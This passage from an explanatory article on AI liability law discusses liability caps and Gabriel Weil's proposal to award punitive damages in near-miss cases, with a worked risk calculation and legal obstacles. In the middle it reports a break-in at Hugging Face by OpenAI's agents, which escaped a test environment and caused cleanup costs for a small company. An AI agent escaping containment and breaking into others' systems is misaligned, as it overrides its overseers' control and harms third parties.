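Kierans and colleagues nevertheless see liability caps as a useful reward for developers that adopt rigorous safety standards and obtain certification from a federal body. That could be a fair exchange if certification were hard to get. A federal regulator already licenses and inspects nuclear plants, whereas frontier developers in the United States need no licence. Damage from a reactor also spreads from a known place, while a faulty model can cause harm wherever people use it.

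### Charging for near misses

No fund can compensate people after a catastrophe that kills most of them or destroys the courts. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, therefore proposes making developers pay for that risk beforehand. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should award punitive damages in near-miss cases, where a model does limited harm that could easily have been far worse. The extra damages would reflect the uninsurable risk the developer took. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

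Suppose a developer's agents have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If five near-miss cases reach court each year, the courts could add $200 million to the damages in each. The developer would then pay for the whole risk, and any precaution that halved the risk would save it $500 million a year. The developer would pay these added damages in stages, while it still had money, so they could influence even a developer that a catastrophe would bankrupt.

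The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could be a candidate for such damages, since the agents did limited harm but showed they could escape a test environment. A court would have to estimate how likely something much worse had been. If the true chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the right charge would be $20 million a case instead of $200 million, and expert witnesses' estimates could easily differ by more than a factor of ten.

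American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. For the small company that spent $36,000 cleaning up after a break-in, a $200 million award would be more than 5,500 times its loss, while an award of nine times its loss would be only $324,000. The Supreme Court has also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case, which makes it harder to charge a developer for putting other people at risk. Legislators could avoid some of these problems by charging developers a fee based on risk, but they would have to make the same uncertain estimate of that risk.

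The proposal also depends on near misses happening and reaching court. If no near miss came before a catastrophe, the charge would never apply. If a near miss could cost $200 million, developers would have a much stronger reason to hide one, or to pay the victim to settle quietly. Courts could reduce that temptation by charging less when a developer reported the incident promptly.
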